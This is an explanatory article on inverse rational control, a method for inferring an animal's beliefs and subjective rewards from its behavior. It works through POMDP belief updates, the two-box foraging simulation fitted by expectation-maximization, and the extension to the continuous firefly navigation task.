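# Inverse rational control: inferring an animal's beliefs and rewards from its behavior

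## Background: acting on beliefs about a world one cannot fully see

Inverse rational control is a method in computational neuroscience for using an animal's behavior to estimate what it believes about its surroundings and how much it values the things it can get there. The method models the animal as choosing the best actions given its values and its beliefs, which may be wrong, and looks for the beliefs and values under which the observed actions would make sense. Economists and machine-learning researchers pursue a similar aim under other names, as Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Both groups face the problem that several different sets of preferences can explain the same behavior.

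A monkey in front of a closed box illustrates most of the problem. Food appears in the box at random and, if the monkey doesn't take it, vanishes at random. A colored light on the lid gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The monkey can press a button to open the box, which takes some effort, or it can wait.

A monkey that presses less often than it should, and so misses food, may believe that food turns up more rarely than it does, or trust the light too little. It may also judge the odds correctly but dislike pressing. Keeping a running estimate of what is in the box takes time, computation, memory and energy, and a monkey that uses less of them will work from a cruder estimate. *Frugal inference for control* includes this burden in its model of the agent. Some of the monkey's choices may also be random. Any of these explanations could account for the same number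 of presses, and telling them apart first requires an exact account of how much the monkey should press.

### Decisions when the state is hidden

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that makes a sequence of choices in a world that changes partly by chance. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by four things: a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function R that gives the expected immediate reward for taking an action in a state. The process is called Markov because it assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

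The agent tries to maximize its reward over the long run. A reward *t* steps away has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends at each step. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states.

In an MDP, the agent always knows what state it is in, though it may not know what its action will lead to. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also covers cases like the monkey's, where the agent can't be sure of the current state. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action has led to a given state. For the box, the states are "food" and "no food", the actions are pressing and waiting, and the observations are the colors of the light plus whatever the monkey finds when the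 box opens. The rates at which food comes and goes determine T, and the value of food and the effort of pressing determine R.

Kaelbling and her colleagues stress that the model makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Pressing the button does both, since the animal gets any food there is and learns whether there was any.

### The belief and how it changes

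An agent that cannot see the state has to act on its past actions and observations. A POMDP agent summarizes these as a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state. Unlike a single best guess, a belief includes how sure the agent is, which matters because an unsure agent may benefit from looking again before acting. For one box, the belief is a single number, the probability *b* that there is food inside.

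Bayes' rule gives the new belief *b*′ after action *a* and observation *o*:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum in the numerator gives the predicted probability of each state before the agent makes its new observation. The factor O then weights each probability by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

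*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) simulates an animal that forages at two such boxes. In one of them, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step when the box is empty and vanishes with probability 0.05 when it is full. The light takes one of five colors, and redder colors are more likely when the box is full. The colors can be numbered from 0 (bluest) to 4 (reddest), and the number treated as the count of heads in four tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 if the box is full and 0.4 if it is empty.

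The monkey has just opened the box and eaten, so it knows the box is empty and *b* = 0. One step later, before it looks at the light, the predicted probability of food is 0.15. The light then shows color 3. A full box gives that color with probability 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.3456, and an empty one with probability 4 × 0.4³ × 0.6 = 0.1536. Multiplying by the predicted probabilities gives 0.3456 × 0.15 = 0.0518 for food and 0.1536 × 0.85 = 0.1306 for no food. Dividing the first product by their sum, 0.1824, gives a new belief of about 0.28. A second 3 on the next step would raise it to 0.58.

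Experimenters have built tasks in which tracking beliefs about a hidden state matters a great deal. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* describes one in which only one of two sites can give reward at any moment, the active site switches occasionally, and even the active site gives reward only some of the time. A single reward therefore proves that the site is active, and ten rewards are no stronger proof. A failure is only partial evidence that the active site has switched. An animal that just averaged its rewards and failures would miss this asymmetry.

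### Why beliefs can stand in for states

Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, it could learn nothing more about the present state, or about which action to choose, from further details of the past. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits this result to Åström's work of 1965. The next belief depends only on the present belief, the action and the next observation, and the present belief and action determine how likely each observation is. Beliefs therefore evolve as a Markov process. Because the agent always knows its own belief, a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action in this belief MDP is the average of R over the original states, weighted by the belief.

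Replacing hidden states with beliefs makes the problem harder to solve. A hidden state with two values becomes a belief that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and with more states the belief has more dimensions. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that finding an exact solution is undecidable over an infinite horizon and PSPACE-hard over a finite one, which means computer scientists believe no efficient general method exists. Researchers who apply these models to animals therefore use approximations. Wu and her colleagues, for instance, divide the belief about each box into a limited number of bins, and they remark that an animal is unlikely to track its uncertainty with arbitrary precision anyway.

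### What an action is worth

Let Q(*b*, *a*) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* at belief *b* and then chooses as well as possible. The Bellman equation defines it in terms of itself:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(b',a')$$

The left-hand term is the immediate reward from the action. For each observation that might follow, the right-hand term includes the value of the best next action given the belief *b*′ that the observation would produce.

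With only one step left, the second term is zero. If food is worth 1 and a press subtracts 0.3, the figures Wu and colleagues use, pressing is worth *b* − 0.3 and waiting is worth 0, so the monkey should press whenever its belief exceeds 0.3. Now consider a monkey with two steps left, a discount factor of 0.9 and a belief of 0.4. Pressing now yields 0.1 on average and leaves the box empty, for a total of about 0.11. Waiting yields nothing at first, but the chance of food rises to 0.47, the light shows a new color, and the monkey can choose to press only if the color is a 2 or redder, for a total of about 0.17. A monkey that skips a press with a positive expected reward may therefore be acting optimally, which is one reason nobody can judge by eye whether it presses too seldom.

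The best policy takes the action with the highest Q, every time. Real animals do not repeat themselves so strictly, and the usual repair is the softmax policy:

$$\pi(a \mid b) = \frac{e^{Q(b,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(b,a')/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how often the agent takes the worse action. With the two values just computed, a temperature of 0.2 has the monkey press 42% of the time, against 4% at a temperature of 0.02. (An agent that knows it will sometimes slip should also put an average in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation. These figures ignore that.)

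The randomness can be interpreted in different ways. Wu and colleagues use the softmax partly for convenience, because their fitting method needs a derivative and a strictly deterministic policy has none. Rawat and Rust give the economists' interpretation, in which the agent does choose the single best action, but based on something the observer has no record of. The apparent randomness would then come from gaps in the observer's data, and the animal may not be noisy at all.

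### Optimal and rational

Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent in a belief MDP seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They explain that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so the reward it expects is the true expected reward. Inverse rational control drops the assumption that the model is correct, so the reward an animal expects may differ from the true expected reward.

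The true parameters of the task, φ, include the rates at which food comes and goes. The animal's internal parameters, θ, include the rates it assumes, how reliable it believes its senses are, and the value it places on food and on effort. Behavior is optimal if it earns the most reward in the real task, governed by φ, and rational if it would earn the most subjective reward if the task matched θ. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call the behavior they model "rational but not optimal".

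Wu and colleagues gave their simulated animal a θ that differs from φ. The animal assumes that food appears with probability 0.2 and vanishes with probability 0.1, and that the coin behind the light lands heads with probability 0.66 for a full box and 0.42 for an empty one. If the monkey has just eaten, one step passes and the light shows a 3, the earlier update with these figures gives a belief of 0.36 that the box is full, whereas a correct model gives 0.28. If this is the last chance to press and a press subtracts 0.3 from the reward, a monkey with the correct model holds back and one with the mistaken model presses. Both are rational, but only the one that holds back is optimal, because the other loses a little on average with each such press.

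Some set of assumptions will justify almost any behavior, so it is fair to worry that calling an animal rational means little. Xaq Pitkow, one of the neuroscientists who developed the method, told April Cashin-Garbutt (2021), in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*, that one cannot simply assume that agents behave rationally, "but we often do!", and that behavior that looks irrational may have a reason nobody has found yet. He also allowed that an animal with a hundred neurons might be doing the best that a hundred neurons can do. Without limits, that attitude would make the hypothesis of rationality impossible to refute. In practice, the model family sets the limits. Wu and colleagues assume that the animal knows the structure of the task and can be wrong only about the numbers in it, and that assumption can turn out to be false.

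### What the experimenter can see

In a laboratory the experimenter sets φ and can record the true state of the world and the animal's actions at every moment. Whether the animal's observations can also be recorded depends on the task. Wu and colleagues treat the colored light as the observation, assuming that the animal's uncertainty comes mostly from the ambiguous light and very little from noise in its nervous system. For an animal that steers by the visual motion around it, Kwon and colleagues instead assume that its brain receives a noisy version of the scene, which nobody else can observe. In both cases the experimenter cannot observe the animal's beliefs or its subjective rewards. The experimenter knows how much food came out of the box, but not how much the monkey valued it or how much it minded pressing.

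One can model behavior without inferring beliefs and rewards. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) reconstructs the decision processes of rats and mice from behavior alone, using a small set of internal states and no prior knowledge of the animal's mechanisms or environment. Such a model may predict the next choice well, but we can't tell from it alone whether a reluctant monkey is pessimistic or lazy.

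Two hypothetical monkeys show why that is hard to say. Both have just emptied the box, one step has passed, and each has a single chance to press. One has the correct model, a press cost of 0.3 and a softmax temperature of 0.2. The other has the mistaken model above, a press cost of 0.38 and a temperature of 0.27, so it finds pressing more unpleasant and chooses a little more erratically.

| Color of the light | Belief, correct model | Belief, mistaken model | Presses, correct model | Presses, mistaken model |
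|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bluest) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 48% | 48% |
| 4 (reddest) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 70% | 70% |

The monkeys press equally often at every color, to the nearest percent, even though their beliefs are 13 points apart at the reddest one. The higher cost and the extra noise hide the mistake almost completely, but it would show in other situations. For example, if the light were off and the box stayed shut for a long time, the belief would settle at 0.75 under the correct model and 0.67 under the mistaken one, and the monkeys would press 90% and 74% of the time. A richer record can therefore distinguish this pair, but it might not distinguish every pair, and an experimenter studying a real animal doesn't start with only two candidates. If both the beliefs and the rewards behind an action are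 unknown, can behavior reveal either?

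## Inverse rational control in a foraging task: the animal is rational but mistaken

According to *Inverse POMDP* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018), behavior can reveal both an animal's beliefs and its rewards if the experimenter imposes "suitably strong model constraints". The main constraint is that the animal is rational and can be wrong only about the numbers in the task. The experimenter then searches for the numbers the animal believes, and the costs and rewards, that would explain its behavior.

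### Why a mistaken model is a good explanation

Experimenters choose a task's rates and payoffs to suit the experiment, but the animal brings expectations it formed elsewhere. Pitkow told Cashin-Garbutt that laboratory tasks have traditionally been very unnatural for animals, and that behavior that looks irrational in them might be perfectly good in the wild. Baylor College of Medicine's *AI helps scientists understand brain activity behind thoughts* describes a hunting animal that hears many noises. If one prey animal is making all of them, the hunter does best to keep pursuing a single noise. A hunter that wrongly believes the noises come from many animals may keep scanning its surroundings instead, which is a poor strategy but would be a good one if its belief were true.

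The foraging monkey shows that this explanation has more content than it may seem to. Suppose the monkey has just emptied the box and the light is off. If food appears with probability λ per step and vanishes with probability ε, the monkey's belief changes from one step to the next like this:

$$b_{t+1} = \lambda + (1-\lambda-\varepsilon)\,b_t$$

After a meal, the animal's belief that the box holds food climbs from zero and levels off at λ/(λ+ε). For the first box, the true rates are λ = 0.15 and ε = 0.05, but the simulated animal of Wu and colleagues believes they are 0.20 and 0.10. Three steps after a meal, it believes the probability of food is 0.44, while the true rates imply 0.37. The two beliefs cross between the eighth and ninth steps, and after twenty steps the mistaken belief is lower, at 0.67 against 0.74.

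So the animal is too hopeful soon after a meal and too pessimistic after a long wait. If its poor results came from a dislike of pressing, we would expect it to press too seldom at both times. An animal that believes one wrong pair of numbers should err in different directions at different times, and the experimenter can check whether it does. I think this is the best reason to take the view seriously, because a merely careless animal would have no reason to err in just this pattern.

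Pitkow contrasts inverse rational control with two other ways of describing behavior. If the brain is a bag of tricks, he argues, one would still have to explain why the animal has those tricks and how it chooses among them. He told Paul Middlebrooks (2025), in *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains*, that a large neural network trained to predict the animal's actions describes what happens but not what the animal should do, and amounts to the same data in another format. In his view, inverse rational control doesn't require behavior to be optimal, but it still rules out some explanations. He added that researchers may also be mistaken about what matters to the animal.

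Neuroscientists who study movement can compare brain activity with muscle activity, but those who study thought have had nothing to compare it with, Pitkow says in the account from Baylor College of Medicine. A running estimate of the animal's beliefs would give them a measurement to compare with brain activity. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) tried the idea on a simulated brain in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*.

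### What earlier methods took as known

Researchers had worked on parts of this problem for two decades. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst works out how an agent values things but assumes that its model of the world is known. Choi and Kim extended the approach to partially observable environments in 2011, still with a known model. Wu and colleagues use "inverse optimal control" for the opposite arrangement, in which the analyst knows the rewards and infers the agent's model of how the world changes or how its senses work. (Other authors often use the term for inferring costs, so the label is a poor guide to what a given method does.)

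A wrong assumption about an animal's beliefs or costs can distort the estimate of the other. The two monkeys in the earlier table pressed as often as each other at every color, but the second had a mistaken model of the box and a press cost of 0.38. An analyst who assumed that this monkey knew the true rates would fit its presses almost perfectly with a cost of 0.30, and so understate how much it dislikes pressing. An analyst who assumed a cost of 0.30 would conclude that its model of the box was correct. Both would get a good fit, so the fit would not reveal the error.

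Wu and her colleagues credit Herman and colleagues (2016) and Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) with earlier work that learned rewards and dynamics together, but only in tasks where the agent sees the full state. An agent in such a task can be wrong about what its actions will lead to, but it never has to estimate the current state, as the monkey must at every step.

The closest relative is Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models of how people work out what others want and believe. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, give the basic rule, which is Bayes' rule applied to an agent's goal *g* and its recorded actions *A*:

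$$P(g \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(A \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The observer starts with some idea of which goals are likely, then favors those that would have led a rational agent to act as this one did. Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) applied this reasoning to beliefs as well as desires. Inverse rational control uses the same logic, with the scientist as the observer.

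In the earlier work, according to Wu and colleagues, the hidden facts stayed the same over time, and the agent didn't know them until it saw them fully. For example, someone walking toward a building may not know whether there is a shop behind it, but will know once they turn the corner. Food in the monkey's box comes and goes, so looking inside tells the monkey only whether food is there at that moment. Baker and colleagues also inferred the agent's rewards but not the rules it assumes for how the world changes, and they searched a grid of candidate values for the best fit. With the nine quantities that Wu and colleagues estimate, a grid of ten values each would require solving a billion decision problems.

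### The two-box task

The full task has two boxes and a resting place between them. At each time step the animal can do nothing, go to one of the three locations, or press the button of the box where it stands. Food gives a reward of 1, and waiting in the middle gives a small "grooming" reward of 0.2. A press still carries a penalty of 0.3 and each move a penalty of 0.2, so crossing from one box to the other, which takes two moves, carries a penalty of 0.4.

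In the second box, food appears with probability 0.10 and vanishes with probability 0.04, but the agent believes these probabilities are 0.15 and 0.08. Its errors about the first box and the colors are the ones described earlier.

A simple calculation shows how such errors can affect where the animal goes. Crossing to the other box and pressing once reduces the animal's reward by 0.7 in total. Ignoring the delay and anything the animal might do instead, the trip is therefore worthwhile only if food is at least 70% likely on arrival. Without information from the colors, the believed probability of food in the second box levels off at 0.71 under the true rates and at 0.65 under the agent's. The agent would therefore never make the trip for a single press without an encouraging color. It might still go if it meant to stay for several meals, but whether that is worthwhile depends on the state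 of the box it left, which changes in the meantime. Taking all of this into account requires solving the whole decision problem.

### Fitting the agent step by step

The experimenter wants the θ that makes the recorded behavior most probable. The parameters θ are four rates, two color parameters, the costs of pressing and moving, and the grooming reward. The experimenter also has to estimate the softmax temperature. The value of food is fixed at 1, because multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same factor would leave the agent's choices unchanged.

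Wu and colleagues start from the binned beliefs described earlier. For any candidate θ, they calculate the probability that a belief moves from one bin to each other bin after a given action and observation. They also let the belief drift at random into neighboring bins, to represent some imprecision in the animal's own estimates. With ten bins for each of the two boxes, for example, there would be 3 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 600 states, counting the three locations and whether the animal has just obtained food.

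They then solve this decision process for the candidate θ. Because the agent follows a softmax policy, the Bellman equation now has an average over actions in place of the maximum:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid b')\,Q(b',a')$$

The solution gives the probability of every action at every belief. In the simpler version of the task in *Inverse POMDP*, the agent in the middle leaves for a box once it believes food is likely enough at either one, and it prefers the box where food seems more likely.

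The next step connects the solution to the data through a hidden Markov model. In this kind of model, an unseen state changes step by step, each state depending only on the one before, and produces signals that an observer can record. Here the unseen state is the animal's belief, and the signals are its actions. The colors and the results of presses, which the experimenter also sees, move the belief from bin to bin. An experimenter who knew θ could calculate the belief exactly from those events if it never drifted. Because it does drift, the experimenter can only infer a probability distribution over the animal's beliefs, which are themselves probabilities.

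The experimenter needs θ to estimate the beliefs and the beliefs to estimate θ. Wu and colleagues solve this circular problem with the expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between the two estimates.

In the expectation step, or E-step, the experimenter assumes the current guess at θ is correct and computes the probability of each sequence of beliefs given the whole record, which includes the monkey's actions as well as the colors. Suppose that, from the colors alone, the monkey's belief is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, and that the monkey has one last chance to press, at a cost of 0.3 and with a temperature of 0.2. It would press 38% of the time with the lower belief and 62% of the time with the higher one. If it presses, the probability of the higher belief rises from 50% to 62%.

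In the maximization step, or M-step, the experimenter holds those probabilities fixed and looks for a better θ. The quantity to increase is

$$F(\theta) = \Big\langle \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid b_t) + \sum_t \log P_\theta(b_{t+1} \mid b_t, a_t, o_{t+1}) \Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over belief sequences, weighted by the probabilities from the E-step. The first sum measures how well the policy accounts for the actions and depends on every parameter. The second measures how well the belief changes fit the agent's assumed rates and color parameters, and rewards and costs play no part in it. The true parameters φ drop out altogether, since the experimenter already has the colors and outcomes that they produced.

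The second sum offers no separate evidence about the animal's model of the world, because nobody has observed the beliefs in it. All the evidence about what the animal assumes comes from its actions, and without them every θ would fit the data equally well.

To improve θ, the experimenter needs to know how each parameter changes the policy. This is easy when only one step is left. If food is 40% likely and a press costs 0.3, a monkey with a softmax temperature of 0.2 presses 62% of the time, and raising the cost by 0.01 lowers this by about 1.2 percentage points. When many steps remain, a higher cost also lowers the value of every future press, which changes future choices and, in turn, the values themselves.

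Wu and colleagues handle this by differentiating both sides of the Bellman equation. For a parameter θᵢ the result is

$$\frac{\partial Q(b,a)}{\partial \theta_i} = c_i(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid b,a) \sum_{a'} \left[ \pi(a' \mid b')\,\frac{\partial Q(b',a')}{\partial \theta_i} + Q(b',a')\,\frac{\partial \pi(a' \mid b')}{\partial \theta_i} \right]$$

The term cᵢ collects the parameter's direct effects on immediate rewards and observation probabilities. The derivative of the softmax policy is linear in the derivatives of Q, so these unknowns appear only linearly. The experimenter can therefore solve for all of them at once with linear algebra, without solving a new decision problem for every small change in a parameter.

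The experimenter then moves θ a little in the direction that increases F, repeats the E-step with the new values, and continues until θ stops improving. Each round makes the recorded behavior more probable, but the search can stop at a local maximum, where every small change to θ makes the behavior less probable even though some distant θ would make it more probable.

### What the fit recovered

Wu and colleagues ran their mistaken agent for 5,000 time steps with a temperature of 0.2, then estimated its parameters from its actions, the colors, its locations and the food it obtained. In a typical run, the estimates were close to the agent's actual parameters, with some discrepancies that partly offset one another. The researchers attribute these discrepancies to limited data and expect more data to reduce them.

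Wu and colleagues report the exact numbers for the simpler version, which has no color cues and gives both boxes the same rates. That version also ran for 5,000 steps.

| Parameter | Agent's value | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance rate, box 1 | 0.10 | 0.1225 | +23% |
| Appearance rate, box 2 | 0.10 | 0.1256 | +26% |
| Disappearance rate, box 1 | 0.01 | 0.0077 | −23% |
| Disappearance rate, box 2 | 0.01 | 0.0124 | +24% |
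| Grooming reward | 0.05 | 0.0360 | −28% |
| Cost of moving | 0.20 | 0.2080 | +4% |
| Cost of pressing | 0.30 | 0.4424 | +47% |

The estimated cost of moving is nearly right, the estimated rates are off by about a quarter, and the estimated cost of pressing is too high by almost half. In this run the agent's believed rates equal the true rates of the task, so an experimenter who took the estimates at face value would wrongly conclude that the animal overestimates how quickly food returns. Before calling a real animal mistaken, one would want to know how large an error the method itself produces. In the main simulation the agent's beliefs about the appearance rates were wrong by 0.05, about twice the estimation error here, so a mistake of that size might well be detectable, but a smaller one might not.

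The agent's moment-to-moment beliefs were recovered better, and in the main simulation the inferred beliefs about both boxes correlated strongly with its actual ones. This is encouraging for finding beliefs in the brain, but part of the agreement comes from the task. Every press resets the belief to zero whatever the parameters are, and the belief then rises along a similar curve for any plausible rates. Even an experimenter who assumed the true task rates would infer beliefs that rise and fall with those of the mistaken animal.

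As a last check, Wu and colleagues built a second agent from the estimated parameters and ran it on the task. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent the same share of its time at each location, and left similar intervals between presses and between trips. The corresponding agent in *Inverse POMDP* did equally well on these measures, even though its cost of pressing was almost 50% higher than the original's. Agreement in such summary statistics is therefore a weak test of the parameters. It shows that the fitted agent imitates the original well, but not why the original acted as it did.

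### Limits of the simulated test

The agent in these tests was a computer program that acted exactly as the method assumes, so the correct answer was always among the candidates. The method must pass such a test to be useful, but passing is no evidence that real animals choose this way. Wu and colleagues propose real foraging data as the next step. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* offers some support for part of this picture. In its experiment, unrestrained monkeys moved among sources of reward and decided when and where to forage based on whether their predictions of reward came true. Those predictions reflected an understanding that waiting longer improves the chance of reward, as a belief about a refilling box should. The experiment does not establish which rates the monkeys assume or whether they act as well as those assumptions allow.

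The simulated agent also knew that food comes and goes at fixed rates and that the two boxes are independent, but real animals may believe neither. Wu and colleagues point out that animals may naturally assume that reward rates change over time even when the experimenter keeps them fixed, or may superstitiously link two unrelated sources of reward. The method can test for such errors if the experimenter includes them in the family of candidate models beforehand. Otherwise it will return the best-fitting member of the wrong family, and the experimenter won't be able to tell from the estimates alone that they are wrong. Pitkow told Middlebrooks that his safeguard is to commit to the inferred assumptions and test whether they still explain the animal's behavior in a new situation.

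The agent's θ stayed the same for all 5,000 steps, but a monkey that opened boxes for that long would have many chances to notice that its expectations were wrong. Pitkow acknowledged to Cashin-Garbutt that if an animal learns, one has to model why it is rational to learn in that particular way. Without such a model, a fit to a long record of behavior would blend the animal's early assumptions with its later ones.

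Finally, the experimenter had access to everything the agent observed. A real monkey may look away from the light or misjudge its shade, and the record would still list the true color as seen. The experimenter would then probably conclude from the fit that the monkey thinks the colors are uninformative, when it had only missed or misjudged some of them.

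## Extending the method to continuous movement

In the two-box task, the monkey chooses from a short list of actions, and the experimenter can record every color the light shows. When an animal steers toward a target, its actions, position, heading and speed all vary continuously, and the experimenter can't record what the animal perceives.

Sorting beliefs into bins, as Wu and colleagues did for foraging, quickly becomes impractical for continuous movement. Suppose an animal keeps track of its two coordinates on the ground, its heading, its forward speed and its turning speed. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) belief about these five quantities takes 20 numbers to describe: five best estimates, plus 15 variances and covariances that describe how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are correlated. Ten bins for each number would give 10²⁰ belief states, compared with 600 in the two-box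 example. The method would also have to compare the values of infinitely many joystick positions. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow raised both problems in 2019, in the first version of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, and tested a solution on a navigation task that neuroscientists were already using.

### The firefly task

A target, the "firefly", flashes on a flat virtual ground and disappears. The subject uses a joystick to drive to where it was, and earns a reward for stopping close enough. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) tested monkeys with targets 1 to 4 meters away and up to 35 degrees to either side. The monkeys could drive at up to 2 meters per second and turn at up to 90 degrees per second. They earned a drop of juice for stopping within 0.6 meters of the target's center, a distance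 the researchers chose so that the monkeys would succeed on about two-thirds of trials. Human subjects had targets up to 6 meters away, and most of these subjects received no feedback.

Small triangles cover the ground. Each lasts about a quarter of a second and then reappears somewhere else at a new angle, so the subject can't use it as a landmark. The triangles stream past as the subject moves, and this optic flow indicates how fast the subject is moving and turning. The subject has to add up these speeds over time to work out where it is, so any errors in them also add up.

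For the forward or the turning speed *s*, Alefantis and colleagues write

$$s_t = G\,a_t + \eta_t, \qquad o_t = s_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *a* is the joystick position, *G* is the gain that converts it into speed, and *o* is the speed the subject perceives. The terms η and ε are random disturbances to the movement and to its perception, respectively.

A subject that knew *G* well could ignore the optic flow and rely on the joystick alone. To test whether subjects do this, Alefantis and colleagues pushed them off course with sudden bursts of motion, changed the gain, and thinned out or removed the triangles. Their results suggest that both monkeys and people relied heavily on optic flow. Any model of this behavior therefore has to account for perceptions that the experimenter cannot record.

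Monkeys are good at the task but make systematic errors. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* shows an example session in which the target was visible for 300 milliseconds and the distance at which the monkey stopped rose by about 0.90 meters for each extra meter to the target. A monkey that overestimates its speed would fall short in this way. If it believes that full tilt gives 2.2 meters per second when the true speed is 2.0, and it ignores the optic flow, it will stop about 9% short at every distance. For a target 4 meters away, it will stop 0.36 meters short, which is close enough to get the juice.

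A monkey that judged its speed perfectly but disliked driving could also stop short, since stopping at the near edge of the reward zone earns the same reward as stopping at the center. But it would tend to fall short by a similar amount at every distance, so comparing its stops across many targets might distinguish a mistaken belief about speed from a dislike of driving.

### One network for many possible animals

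To fit θ, the experimenter must know how a rational animal would steer under each candidate θ. Solving a new control problem for every candidate would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues train one pair of neural networks in advance to solve the whole family of problems. One network, the critic, estimates the value Q of a joystick position for a given belief. The other, the actor, is trained to output joystick positions with high estimated Q. Both networks also take θ as an input, so the experimenter can model a different animal by changing θ.

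Each training episode begins with a random draw of θ. The simulated animal then steers through a world in which θ is true, and the networks learn from the rewards it collects. Training therefore makes the animal rational under θ, though its choices may be poor in the experiment, where φ is true instead.

The animal's belief comes from an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the last belief and action and then corrects the prediction using the new observation. Suppose an animal expects its joystick position to produce 2.0 meters per second, but the optic flow corresponds to 1.6. If it assumes that disturbances to its movement and errors in its perception are equally large, it estimates its speed as 1.8, halfway between the two. If it assumes that its perceptual errors are twice as large as the disturbances, it gives the optic flow a fifth of the weight and estimates 1.92.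 If the true speed is 1.6, after one second the animal will overestimate the distance it has traveled by 0.2 meters under the first assumption and 0.32 meters under the second.

The filter is called "extended" because position depends nonlinearly on heading, and it approximates that relation with a straight line at each step. This keeps the belief Gaussian. Kwon and colleagues checked the approximation against a more flexible method, the particle filter, and found the approximation reasonable for the firefly task.

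Once the networks are trained, the experimenter can try a new θ by changing an input. But if training leaves the networks steering badly for some θ, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that no rational animal with that θ would have produced the data.

### Estimating what the animal perceived

The experimenter records the true states *s* and the actions *a*, but not the observations *o* or the beliefs *b*. The logarithm of the probability of all four together is a sum over time:

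$$\ln p(s,o,b,a \mid \phi,\theta) = \text{const} + \sum_t \big[\ln T(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1};\phi) + \ln O(o_t \mid s_t;\theta) + \ln p(b_t \mid b_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t;\theta) + \ln \pi(a_t \mid b_t;\theta)\big]$$

The term with T depends only on φ, so it drops out, as φ did in the foraging task. The term for *b* describes the belief update, and the Kalman filter leaves nothing in that update to chance. Given a sequence of observations and actions, the beliefs follow by calculation, and the term drops out. Two terms that depend on θ remain:

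$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{l}\sum_t \left[\ln O(o^{(l)}_t \mid s_t;\theta) + \ln \pi(a_t \mid b^{(l)}_t;\theta)\right]$$

The observation term measures how plausible the animal's perceptions are, given the true motion and the noise that θ assigns to its senses. The policy term measures how well its actions fit its beliefs. (The policy has to give some probability to actions near the best one, or the smallest deviation would rule out the correct θ.)

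The belief term drops out only if the experimenter recalculates the beliefs whenever θ changes. The filter produces exactly one result for each θ, so beliefs calculated with an old value would be impossible under a new one. θ then affects the policy term in two ways. A monkey that assumes a different gain will have a different belief about where it is, and it will also steer differently even when its belief is the same.

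The index *l* counts possible histories of what the animal perceived. Averaging over every possible history is infeasible, so Kwon and colleagues use Monte Carlo expectation-maximization, a version of the algorithm from the foraging task that averages over 50 sampled histories. The recorded actions have to influence which histories are likely, because otherwise the observation term would favor the noise level that generated the samples. For example, if a monkey swerves left for no visible reason, histories in which it perceived itself drifting right become more probable.

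The simpler 2019 version assumed that the animal received the most probable observation at each moment, which is the true speed when the noise is symmetric and centered on the truth. Any wandering caused by misperception would then have to be explained by something else, such as noise in the actions or an incorrect gain.

### What simulated agents showed

Daptardar and his coauthors began with a one-dimensional firefly task, in which the agent could only go left, go right or stop, and received no observations after it set off. They estimated the agent's assumed gain and the size of the random disturbances. The true value lay within the 95% confidence interval in almost all cases. In two dimensions, they estimated a forward gain, a turning gain and one noise parameter, and also recovered the agent's changing beliefs about its position and speed.

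Kwon and colleagues tested the sampling method on 500 simulated trajectories, each for one firefly and each with about 5 to 15 time steps. The estimated parameters closely matched the agents' true ones. In a supplement, they show that the fractional error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of trajectories, so halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories. The errors they plot for the two gains are roughly between 1% and 3% with 10 to 100 trajectories, a small amount of data compared with the hundreds of trials that real subjects complete.

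The gains are probably among the easier parameters to estimate, because an animal that misjudges a gain repeatedly stops in the wrong place. The supplement does not plot a similar curve for how much the agent minds effort, and in the foraging simulation the cost of pressing had the largest error.

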